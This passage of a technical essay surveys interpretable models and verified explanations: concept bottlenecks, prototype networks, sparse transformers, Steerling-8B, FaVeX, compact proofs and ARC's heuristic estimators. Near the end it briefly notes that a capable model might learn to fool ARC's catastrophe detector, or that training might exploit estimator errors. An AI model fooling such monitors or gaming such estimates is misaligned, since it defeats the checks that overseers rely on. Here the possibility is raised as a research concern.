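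Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. The weaker would make anyone who introduces an opaque model report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal seems clearly worthwhile, because it would show buyers how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing a readable model in their own case.

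### The supply of equally good models

Rudin's technical argument starts from the fact that a finite dataset rarely determines a single best model. The models whose accuracy is close to the best are called the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory and supports it by observing that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

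D'Amour and colleagues, in their work on underspecification, treat the same fact as a warning, because equally accurate networks can behave differently in use. The two views are compatible. A large set of accurate models gives developers a choice, but a simple model isn't necessarily a reliable one. In the earlier example, where x1 − x2 and |x1 − x2| got identical test scores, a search for the simplest accurate model would find x1 − x2, the wrong function. But because the rule is simple enough to read, someone who knows the output should be a distance could see that it allows negative ones.

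For images, the set of accurate models may be enormous and still contain none that a person can follow. No short rule about individual pixels can recognise a sparrow, so the designer first has to give the model concepts that people understand.

### Readable models still need careful readers

*No silver bullet* objects that even short rule lists don't explain themselves. For example, Rudin's list predicts an arrest for a 40-year-old with five prior offences. Reading down the list gives the reason "not a man aged 18 to 20, not aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and more than three prior offences". But age and sex make no difference here, because the list predicts an arrest for everyone with five prior offences. A reader can spot this in a list of three rules but might not in a tree with hundreds of branches. A program can quickly remove the redundant conditions from both trees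 and lists.

Philosophers disagree about what this means for medicine. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) argues that opacity is a problem if it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients or for clinicians to make good decisions with it. The paper compares post-hoc explanation, reliabilism and interpretability by design, and finds the last most promising. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports the opposing view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque, and adds that simple models cannot capture many real problems.

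Caruana's additive model supports Grote on the first point, since reading it exposed a rule that would have failed in use. The second point is less well supported, because in the apartment experiments, people who could see a model's exact weights corrected its worst error less than people who couldn't. Readability may therefore be more useful to a developer who studies the model for weeks than to a doctor who consults it briefly.

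### Networks that predict through concepts

A concept bottleneck network makes its prediction in two steps. The first part turns an image into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "black wings", and the second predicts the category from those scores:

image → concept scores → category

Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the category. A user can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the network that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

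The concept scores can carry information that their names don't suggest, a fault called leakage. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of crows and ravens, and the only concept is "black wings". Every bird has black wings, so the concept can't distinguish the species. But if the first part of the network gives every crow a score of 0.90 and every raven 0.99, the second part can separate them perfectly. Someone who reads the scores will see that the network has correctly recognised black wings, but not how it tells the species apart. If a user corrects a crow's score to 1, the network may classify the bird as a raven.

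Researchers measure leakage by comparing the predicted concept Ĉ with the true concept C. There is leakage about the category Y if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the accuracy a network achieves beyond the best possible with the true concepts. Here that is 50 percentage points.

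One repair is to round every concept score to 0 or 1, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls ad hoc. Rounding removes the secret code in the example, but the network can then only guess the species. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence each other and which may influence the category, and reports less leakage.

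A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that a network's concepts explain its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the category in four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the category from the image rather than from its concepts, which therefore don't explain the prediction.

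Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the field is wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a network that must recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" has to get the missing information another way. Even when software proposes the concepts, these networks tend to be less accurate than opaque ones, so for images there does seem to be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin doubts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the network to predict well when users have set every concept to its true value. Leakage can then improve accuracy without causing users' corrections to make predictions worse.

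This is a reasonable defence of leaky networks as tools that people can correct, but it is less reassuring about their reliability, because a channel that carries the missing information about scales can also carry a hospital's marker. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside because all deep networks have them, even though the purpose of a readable network was to let people find such shortcuts.

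### Networks that compare images with examples

Prototype networks get their vocabulary from the training images. The best-known design, which Rudin helped to develop, identifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds it has seen, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. An ordinary network first computes a list of numbers, F, for each location in the image. Each prototype p is a similar list, and its score is the greatest similarity anywhere in the image:

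s = max over locations of similarity(F, p)

The network adds up these scores with fixed weights to get a total for each species. During training, it replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that people can look at it. The network computes its answer from these comparisons, so they are not a reconstruction made afterward. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from.

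The user sees two patches and a claim that they are similar. The network measures similarity between lists of numbers, which may reflect colour, texture or something no person would notice. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes people can hardly see, including the traces left by image compression, could greatly alter these similarities. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim and colleagues asked people to judge the matches, and people's judgements often differed from the network's. People also tended to trust the explanations even when the prediction was wrong. The explanation is faithful in the sense that the network did compute those scores, but a reader may misinterpret "this looks like that".

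Prototypes can also become redundant. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training, which rewards a network for representing all images of a species similarly. A species' prototypes then drift towards the same average, and several that should show the head, throat and wing all respond to one spot. The proposed method forces the prototypes of a species to be at right angles to one another, so that they can't coincide, and lets training switch off any that the species doesn't need. The paper reports higher accuracy and more faithful explanations.

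Jia and colleagues recognise that prototypes at right angles to each other aren't necessarily meaningful. If all prototypes have equal weight, their method scores a location by adding the squares of its projections onto them. For a location with values (3, 4), the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 9 + 16 = 25. Turning both prototypes by 45 degrees gives 24.5 + 0.5 = 25. The prediction is the same, but the first pair suggests that two parts mattered, while the second suggests that only one did. Jia and colleagues therefore add penalties that favour prototypes which respond to small, separate areas. This should help people see which part of the bird each prototype matches, but it doesn't ensure that they would find the two similar.

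### Guarantees without a readable rule

Some designs guarantee one property of a network and leave the rest opaque. In a monotone network, for example, raising a chosen input while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. One way to build one is to forbid negative weights on every path from that input to the output and use activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. Raising the input then raises the neurons it reaches or leaves them unchanged.

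A bank could use a monotone model to promise that a higher income will never count against an applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete attribution scores can't establish even whether earning more would help one particular person. Rudin places monotone models at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum of interpretable models.

If a network has no negative weights and uses only ReLU activations, the effect of income can grow steeper but never level off, so designers add activation functions that flatten out. The function being learned must also be monotone. For example, no monotone network can compute |x1 − x2|, which falls as x1 rises towards x2.

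A correct constraint can lower a model's accuracy on test data while making it safer to use. Forcing the pneumonia model to treat asthma as a risk would have made it fit the hospital's records less well, because asthma patients in those records survived more often. But the model would have been better at deciding who could safely wait.

Lipschitz networks limit how fast the outputs can change. Let L be the Lipschitz constant (called K earlier) of the map from the input to the list of category scores, and let m be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next. The answer cannot change within a distance of

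m / (√2 L)

Suppose L is 1 and the scores are 2.1 for "cat", 1.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for "horse", so that m is 0.7. The smallest change to the scores that produces a tie lowers "cat" by 0.35 and raises "dog" by 0.35. This moves the list of scores by √(0.35² + 0.35²), or about 0.495, and because L is 1, the image has to move at least that far. The √2 appears because an attacker can change both scores at once. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, this distance equals a change of about 126 to a single colour value, on the scale of 0 to 255, or about 2 to every value.

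Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't help, because it would multiply both m and L by ten. The network has to learn wider margins without making its scores change faster, which is difficult when images from different categories are close together. With L = 1, a guaranteed distance of 36/255 requires a margin of about 0.2. Networks with this guarantee are still less accurate. LipNeXt classified only 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 90% for the best unconstrained classifiers.

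### Language models with most connections removed

OpenAI has tried to simplify a language model's inner workings instead of giving it a vocabulary. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

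They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

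Another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. They could also cause errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. Understanding the circuit led to a test that people might not otherwise have tried, and the long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, which had not been designed to be readable.

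Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models, and found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, both problems remain. Gao and colleagues therefore propose using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In one experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with maps that translated activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single one.

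The circuits may also be less faithful to the model than they look. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits differ from the model's actual computations. A search for the smallest set of parts that can do a task may find a method that the full model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit badly damages performance on its task, but they acknowledge that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test.

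In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights without choosing tasks in advance. They removed one nonzero weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule counted as reliable only if it also worked on new text. They found reliable rules for 15.0% of the sampled weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in the second model's non-sparse counterpart. This is a large improvement, but at least 85% of the sampled weights in each sparse model still lack a reliable short description.

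An approach that takes less compute limits how many neurons can be active at once without constraining the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that most neurons in such a model have a single clear meaning, and that making the model moderately wider offsets the loss in performance. Its evidence for clear meanings includes an automatic score of how well descriptions fit neurons. This score should be treated with some caution because features from random networks have also done well on similar scores.

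### A language model built around named concepts

The most ambitious readable language model so far is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. One of them is Julius Adebayo, who led the randomisation tests of saliency maps. Software first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts. Just before the model chooses a word, it has to rewrite its internal state as a sum

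h = k + u + ε

where k is a mixture of named concepts, u is a mixture of concepts that the model found for itself and nobody has named, and ε is whatever remains. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible word splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. Each word depends on at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, apart from the remainder.

Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden words, which also helps with input attributions. Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and a hidden word is a natural choice because the model has learned to treat it as missing information.

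Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concept layer. The largest used up to about 1,000 times as much computing power as the smallest. The layer made the models perform slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with size. They also compared Steerling-8B with ordinary models of similar size, most of which used more computing power. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the basic models and on six different tests for the versions trained to follow instructions.

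| Model | Basic version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Madsen and colleagues call the model competitive because its basic version came within about 10% of the others' average. The instruction-following version, which is closer to what people use, scored 26% below the average of the five others. Some of that gap may come from less computing power and from training text with little mathematics and code, so it doesn't measure only how much readability lowers performance. But the ordinary models in the table came out between 2023 and early 2025, and today's leading models perform far better than all of them.

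It is also unclear how much of Steerling-8B people can interpret. In the instruction-following version, concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions to a word's score, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. Instruction training also made named and unnamed concepts overlap more, which makes it harder to attribute a word to a named concept. Controlling the model through its concepts worked only moderately well. Adding a concept's direction to the model's internal state scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of fluency and relevance, while putting the concept in an earlier version's prompt scored 1.16.

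The exact arithmetic covers only the last step. The concept layer holds about 4% of the model's parameters, and the rest form a transformer that determines which concepts are present in ways nobody can interpret. A developer can see how much the concept "medical advice" raises a word's score, but not why the transformer activated that concept. A shortcut in the transformer could activate the wrong concept, and the explanation would still show that concept's exact contribution without revealing the error.

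## Do proofs and explanations depend on each other?

Steerling-8B's explanations are exact only for the last step of its computation. A verifier analyses a network from input to output, so some researchers use verifiers to produce explanations that come with a proof. Others use an explanation of a network to shorten a proof about it. Both ideas have worked, but only on networks far smaller than Steerling-8B.

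### Explanations that come with a proof

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee a network's answer, whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that the guarantee would fail if any one feature in the set were also allowed to vary. For neural networks, researchers typically let the other features vary only within a distance ε of their original values, because replacing most of a picture usually changes the answer.

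A verifier can find such a set by freeing features one at a time. It lets the first feature vary and tries to prove that the answer stays the same. If it succeeds, that feature stays free. If it finds a counterexample, it fixes the feature at its original value and adds it to the explanation. It then repeats this for each remaining feature, letting those already freed vary too.

The program from the section on testing reports that two measurements match if |x1 − x2| is at most 0.05, so it reports a match at (1, 1). With ε = 0.1, freeing x1 lets it fall to 0.9, which breaks the match, so x1 belongs in the explanation. The same is true of x2. SHAP was less helpful here, since it gave both inputs a score of zero when the baseline was (0, 0). With ε = 0.02, both inputs can vary at once without differing by more than 0.04, so the explanation is empty, and an empty explanation is a proof of local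 robustness.

With ε = 0.04, the result depends on the order in which the verifier frees the inputs. Freeing x1 is safe, but freeing x2 as well would let the inputs differ by 0.08, so the explanation is x2. A verifier that freed x2 first would return x1. Both explanations are correct, but someone who saw only one might conclude that the program ignores the other measurement.

The order matters in real networks too. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tried several orders on a small network that recognises traffic signs. The explanations averaged 737 features with one order and 352 with another. Even the shorter explanations may not be the shortest possible, because the procedure guarantees only that no feature can be dropped from them.

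### What these explanations cost

A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so this procedure may run the verifier 784 times, and each run can require a long branch-and-bound search. De Palma and colleagues wrote a program, FaVeX, that saves time in three ways. It frees large groups of pixels at once and halves a group when the proof fails. It reuses the case splits from the previous run, and it looks for a counterexample near the input that came closest to being one in that run. On the traffic-sign network, FaVeX took 26 seconds on average, compared with 345 for a plain halving strategy.

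On larger networks the verifier often runs out of time. When it does, the pixel it was checking has to stay fixed, even though it may be irrelevant. With a network of about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per check, the ordinary procedure took four hours per digit and left 452 pixels fixed. It had found no counterexample for any of them, so it was not known which ones mattered.

FaVeX can instead list the undecided pixels separately and leave them free while it tests later ones, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same network, it took 74 minutes, found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. The guarantee still requires fixing both groups. A counterexample is also weaker evidence than it seems that a pixel matters, because it may depend on changing the undecided pixels too.

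The table shows FaVeX's average results for handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The results for the two larger networks come from the version that lists undecided pixels separately.

| ReLUs (approximate) | Permitted change ε | Pixels in the explanation, of 784 | Time per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
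| 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

The last row is an average over only three digits, and its network was specially trained to be easier to verify. The proof is sound, but a developer can learn little from an explanation that covers 457 pixels, more than half of the image.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, save time by checking for one particular mistake. Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit is more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign, so the user names the dangerous alternative. Their program, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly each affects the score of that alternative. It then finds the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can vary by ε while the right answer provably stays ahead of the alternative. Adding pixels can only make the proof harder, so ViTaX can use binary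 search, which takes about ten proof attempts for an image of a digit.

ViTaX took 47 seconds per traffic sign, compared with 1,536 for VeriX, an earlier program that frees pixels one at a time. Its sets averaged 31 features, compared with VeriX's 765. Wang and colleagues present the smaller sets as an advantage because people can take them in more easily, but they also make ViTaX's guarantee weaker. ViTaX lists the features that may change, and its proof doesn't cover changes to any others. A short list from VeriX would be a strong guarantee, because VeriX lists the features that must stay fixed. ViTaX's proof also doesn't exclude other mistakes, such as reading the stop sign as "no passing".

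ViTaX also handled image classifiers with up to about 690,000 parameters, taking roughly a minute per digit. For these it used a different solver, CP-Star. The theorem behind ViTaX's guarantee assumes that the solver is sound.

### Proofs that rest on an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs. They chose a task in which the right answer has an exact definition, which was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, which answered 99.92% of inputs correctly on average.

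A computer can run the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This proves the network's exact accuracy without requiring an explanation of how the network works. But each additional number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64, and four was the most that Gross and colleagues could manage.

To shorten the proof, the researchers worked out what the transformers do. The attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and the network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. In the list 21, 20, 20, 20, the largest number gets 3.4 parts out of 6.4, or about 53% of the weight. In the list 21, 5, 5, 5, it gets almost all of the weight.

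Since the network averages in this way, a proof only has to check simplified lists made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network is right on all the simplified versions of a list, it must be right on the list itself. This takes about four million times less arithmetic than checking every list. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, for example by treating all numbers well below the largest as equally harmless.

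| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four proofs are valid, and the true accuracy is the same in each case. The figures fall because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. For instance, the transformers' attention scores almost perfectly follow one pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. That pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. But the network computes the scores by multiplying four tables of numbers. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and allowed for the worst combination of the parts left out, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the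 proof established nothing.

Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.001. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But unless someone can prove that they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. If the right answer's score is 1 higher than any other, the network is safe in practice, but the proof fails. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will be worse in larger networks, because they have more layers in which errors can build up.

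### Is proof the right test of an explanation?

These experiments suggest that explanations can be graded by the proofs they produce. Among the 151 transformers, those whose attention scores followed the single pattern more closely tended to get better bounds from proofs of the same length, so more faithful explanations tended to give tighter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a proof that is both short and tight shows that the explanation is simple and accurate.

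Success in this test is strong evidence for an explanation because it covers every input and can't come from a lucky choice of examples. Failure is much weaker evidence that the explanation is wrong. For example, "the network attends to larger numbers and copies them" is a good description of these transformers. It ignores the part of the attention step that depends on a number's position in the list, and accuracy stayed at 99.9% when Gross and colleagues removed that part. Yet some of the proofs based on the description could only guarantee an accuracy of almost zero. An experiment that removes the unexplained part measures its actual effect, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst effect it could have. The experiment is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know how the network usually works, and the proof to someone who expects an attacker.

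A verifier can also test a heat map by fixing the highest-scoring pixels, letting the others vary by up to ε, and trying to prove that the answer stays the same. This gives "these pixels determined the answer" a definite meaning, which Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attribution scores lack. A successful proof shows only that the fixed pixels are sufficient for the answer within that range, not that they are a good reason for it.

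### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to avoid worst-case assumptions altogether. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed "heuristic arguments" as a third option that might be easier than interpretability or formal verification. A heuristic argument uses a network's structure to estimate its behaviour, and presumes that quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For the 10,000 small effects, it would give the sensible estimate of 0.1. Unlike a proof, that estimate can be overturned by a later argument.

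ARC mainly wants to estimate the risk of rare disasters. In *Competing with sampling*, it imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that chance directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three separate chances would take only about three million.

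This estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 10¹². From the separate chances alone, one can prove only that the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million. This is a serious weakness, because failures of complicated systems often have a common cause. ARC answers that a good explanation of the network would include any connection between the conditions, and the estimate would then take it into account.

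ARC expects these explanations to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, not a person, and perhaps to be as long and as hard to read as the network itself. It conjectures that every network has an explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. If that is right, it also provides a less strict test of an explanation than proof does, because an explanation is good enough when it makes sampling unnecessary.

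The network |x1 − x2| shows how one can estimate an average without running anything. Suppose both inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The total entering each hidden neuron, x1 − x2 or x2 − x1, then has mean 0 and variance 2. For a normal total with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output of a ReLU is

σ / √(2π)

or about 0.564 here. Adding the two neurons gives 1.128, which is exactly right. Sampling would need about 7,300 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

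The spread of the outputs is harder to calculate. If we assume the two neurons are independent, the variance of their sum is 1.36, but the true variance is 0.73 because the neurons are never positive at the same time. To calculate it correctly, the method has to track how the neurons vary together, and for larger networks it may also have to track relations among three or four neurons at once.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers, this advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments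 used ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

The results for rare events bear more directly on reliability. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. That many random samples would probably include no events much rarer than one in 5,695, so sampling can't usefully estimate their probability. Their method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695, with a typical error below 30%. The rule of three gives only an upper limit, which is about one in 1,900 after 5,695 runs without the event.

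The method has major limitations. On networks with eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the algorithms often have a longer running time than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware. The most important limitation is that the networks were untrained, with random weights. In a trained network, particular relations among many neurons may matter a great deal, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to build up this information during training and has made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. In 2026 it also ran a contest with AIcrowd, with $100,000 in prizes, to find better estimators for deeper networks, though these still had random weights.

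Some evidence suggests that deliberately looking for failures works better than calculating. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes earlier work in which methods based on a network's activations beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling draws inputs that are likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for this bias, so it is related to adversarial testing. Plain sampling is therefore a rather weak baseline.

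### Do the two routes need each other?

Huang and colleagues' formula gives certification and explanation separate roles. The work in this section supports a closer connection, in which each can partly serve the other's purpose, though neither strictly needs the other. Researchers proved properties of the aircraft networks without an explanation of how the networks worked, and others confirmed that COVID-19 classifiers relied on X-ray markers by swapping the markers, without a formal proof.

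Explanations may be most useful for choosing what to prove. For a chest X-ray, a verifier could let the pixels around a marker take any value from black to white, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the diagnosis can change. A proof that it can't would show that the marker does not decide the diagnosis of that X-ray, which is much more relevant than an ordinary proof of robustness to tiny changes. But someone first has to suspect that the network relies on the marker, and a saliency map can raise that suspicion.

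People can write other specifications without knowing anything about the network. The properties of the aircraft networks came from knowledge of flying, and "the program does not crash" came from what everyone wants of a program. An explanation helps most when the requirement is that a network not rely on the wrong things, because nobody can list all of them in advance.

Heuristic arguments don't remove the specification problem. ARC's plan requires a catastrophe detector, which would itself be an AI system, and ARC admits that a cleverer model might learn to fool it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the eventual aim as training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophes is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate throughout this training, which might otherwise exploit its mistakes and lower the estimate without making catastrophes less likely.

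None of these links yet holds for networks as large as current language models. Qwen3-32B, whose neurons Cammarata studied, has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the largest network explained with FaVeX, and about four million times as many as the transformers that find the largest of four numbers. De Palma and colleagues also expect that their method would have to change substantially to work on text, because words can't be changed slightly, as pixels can. For language models, researchers have to rely on experiments instead of proofs, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of Texas.
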